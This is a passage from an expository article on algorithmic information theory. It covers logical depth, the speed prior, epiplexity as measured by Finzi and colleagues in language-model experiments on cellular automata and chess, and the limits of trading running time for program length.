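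A short program can still print the string by running this search, which takes about 2^(n−1) · t(n) steps. For n = 100, the program is nearly 100 bits shorter and takes about 2⁹⁹ times as long. The time roughly doubles for each bit saved, as in universal search. This is only an upper limit on the extra time, because a faster short program might exist.

### Logical depth

Some objects are useful because they store the results of a long computation. A complete table of the best moves in chess contains little algorithmic information, because a short program could derive it from the rules. But the program would take far too long to run, so the table would still be useful to a player.

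Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this, called logical depth, in 1988. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) defines the logical depth of a string x at significance level c as the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly, and so are a million coin flips, because the shortest program more or less contains them. The chess table is presumably deep, though nobody has ruled out a short program that produces it quickly.

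The table of all halting answers for programs of up to n bits is extremely deep, because anyone who rebuilds it from a short description must wait for the slowest halting program. That wait grows as fast as the busy beaver function, whose logarithm eventually exceeds the length of the full table, about 2^(n+1) bits. Kt adds program length in bits to the logarithm of running time, so for large n storing the full table gives the lower total.

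Raising the significance level by one bit can greatly reduce a string's logical depth. *On the logical depth function* (2013) describes a sequence of strings for which this shortens the running time by an amount that grows faster than any computable function, though no faster than the busy beaver function. *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (2019) identifies a mistake in an earlier proof, which assumed that only one incompressible program prints each string. That assumption is false for Turing machines in general, but the argument works for reversible machines, whose steps can always be undone. Reversible machines can imitate ordinary ones with little loss of speed.

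A saving this large is consistent with the limit of one doubling per bit, because someone who tries both values of the missing bit may get two different strings and can't check which one is x without already having x.

One can also measure depth in bits, as the length of the shortest description of a sufficiently long waiting time. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* shows that changing the universal machine makes little difference on this scale. But converting an ordinary running time to this scale requires the inverse of the busy beaver function, which no program can compute.

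### The speed prior

The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so a program that takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps to make a prediction counts as much as an equally long one that takes ten. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that favours fast programs as well as short ones. A close relative gives a program of l bits the weight

2^(−l) / t,

where t is the time it takes to print the data so far. The logarithm of this weight is −(l + log₂ t), the quantity that Kt minimizes, with the sign reversed.

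An agent can approximate this prior without solving the halting problem. To estimate a program's weight to within ε, it runs the program for 2^(−l)/ε steps. If the program is still running, its weight is below ε, whether or not it later halts. But Achille and Soatto cite a result by Filan and colleagues that the time needed grows doubly exponentially as ε shrinks.

The weights limit an agent's total prediction loss. The loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to the bit that came next. If a program of length l prints the whole sequence in time t, the total loss is at most l + log₂ t. Under the Solomonoff prior, the limit is l.

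For example, suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits. Over a million bits, log₂ t is about 40, so the loss is at most about 140 bits, compared with 100 without the time penalty. Guessing at random would lose a million bits. If the program takes 2ⁿ steps, the limit is 100 + n bits, which is no better than guessing. The speed prior therefore adds little loss when a fast program generates the data, but gives no useful guarantee when the program is this slow.

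Like Calude and Stay's distribution of running times, which used nearly the same weights, the speed prior makes slow programs unlikely only by assumption.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure an observer with limited time can find in data. The observer describes the data X in two parts. The first is a program P that gives each possible data set a probability and always finishes within a time limit T. The second is a code that picks out the actual data, with an average length of E[log₂ 1/P(X)] bits. The best program P* minimizes the total

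|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". They call the average length of the second part the *time-bounded entropy*. Roughly, epiplexity measures the patterns that the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. These definitions exclude programs that never halt, because P must finish within the time limit.

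A pseudorandom generator shows how much this split depends on time. It expands a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can find the seed and needs little more than 256 bits to describe the string. An observer limited to polynomial time can take only a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. Finzi and colleagues prove that for this observer, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the string and the epiplexity is almost constant. If given the seed, the same observer could describe the string in little more than 256 bits instead of nearly a million. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

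Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The three rules compared are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Rule 15 produced little epiplexity or entropy. Rule 30 produced maximum entropy but no epiplexity, because the models learned nothing. Rule 54 produced a lot of epiplexity and a moderate amount of entropy.

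In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row from the model. The computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with the model testing all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells, much as the agent with the safe tests combinations.

A further experiment with rule 54 gives the most direct evidence that computing can replace program length. Some models predicted the final row directly, and others worked out the intermediate rows first. With a small computing budget, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the direct models were learning how patterns in the rows move and collide. Above a certain budget, working step by step gave the shorter total description, and both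 description length and epiplexity dropped abruptly. With enough computing, a model probably needs only the short rule. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect that more computing normally reveals more structure in natural data.

They also measured chess games, text and images. Models learned more structure from games written with the final position first and the moves after it, although this order was harder to predict. After further training, these models were as good at chess puzzles as models trained with the moves first, and better at judging which side was ahead. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the models.

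These figures are estimates, since nobody can search all programs for P*. A quick method adds up how far a neural network's loss at each point in training exceeds its final loss. A stricter method encodes the training process itself and takes two to ten times as long. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank data sets similarly, so the rankings are more reliable than the bit counts.

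The proven results are also much weaker than the experiments suggest. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues show that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits of data, that lower bound is about 20 bits, up to a constant factor. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task.

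### Whether one exchange rate can exist

The best candidate for a general rate is one doubling of running time per bit of program length, but the resulting limit on universal search depends on the machine. If programs for one universal machine need a 100-bit translator to run on another, the limit rises by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, although each further bit still doubles it.

The rate can change if one machine is much slower than the other. A Turing machine with one tape takes on the order of n² steps to recognize a palindrome of n symbols, while a machine with two tapes takes only on the order of n. Since log₂ n² is 2 · log₂ n, the running time counts for about twice as many bits on the one-tape machine. Kt is therefore stable only between machines that can simulate each other with a roughly constant slowdown.

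The form of a hint matters as much as its length. Suppose the agent with the safe learns 20 digits of a scrambled version of the combination, and the scrambling is easy to compute but hard to reverse. About 2²⁰ combinations fit this hint, as many as would fit the first 20 digits of the combination itself. But the agent can find them only by scrambling candidates one by one, and it has time for only a millionth of all the candidates, so its chance of opening the safe stays at about one in a million.

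Halpern and Pass give a similar example. An agent wins $100 for guessing a number from 1 to 100, and an informant will reveal the number if the agent can factor the product of two large primes. If we ignore computation, talking to the informant is worth $99, but it is worth almost nothing if factoring the product is too hard for the agent.

Under a time limit, objects whose shortest descriptions were equally long without one can also need descriptions of different lengths. Some n-bit strings can be printed by a program of at most k · log₂ n bits that knows n and has unlimited time. Daylight and colleagues prove that under a given computable time limit, a fixed share of these strings need almost n bits. If the limit allows at least a suitable multiple of n steps, another fixed share need no extra bits, because they are short strings padded with zeros. An agent that knows only the length of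 an object's shortest description therefore can't tell how much a time limit will add to it.

For an agent with limited time, the total information in X and Y can depend on which it learns first. In ordinary information theory, the order makes no difference. Finzi and colleagues prove that it does for time-bounded entropy if one-way permutations exist, meaning reversible scramblings that are easy to compute but hard to undo. If Y is the scrambled version of X, an observer who sees X first can compute Y, but one who sees Y first finds X hard to predict, so the total is higher when Y comes first. Any rate for trading running time against bits would therefore have to depend on what the agent already knows and the order in which it learned it.

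Memory, like time, can replace information. Suppose a secret string has n bits, and each example shows a random selection of positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones there. An agent with about n² bits of memory can store about n examples and find the secret by solving a system of equations. Finzi and colleagues cite Ran Raz's 2018 proof that an agent whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples, however much time it has.
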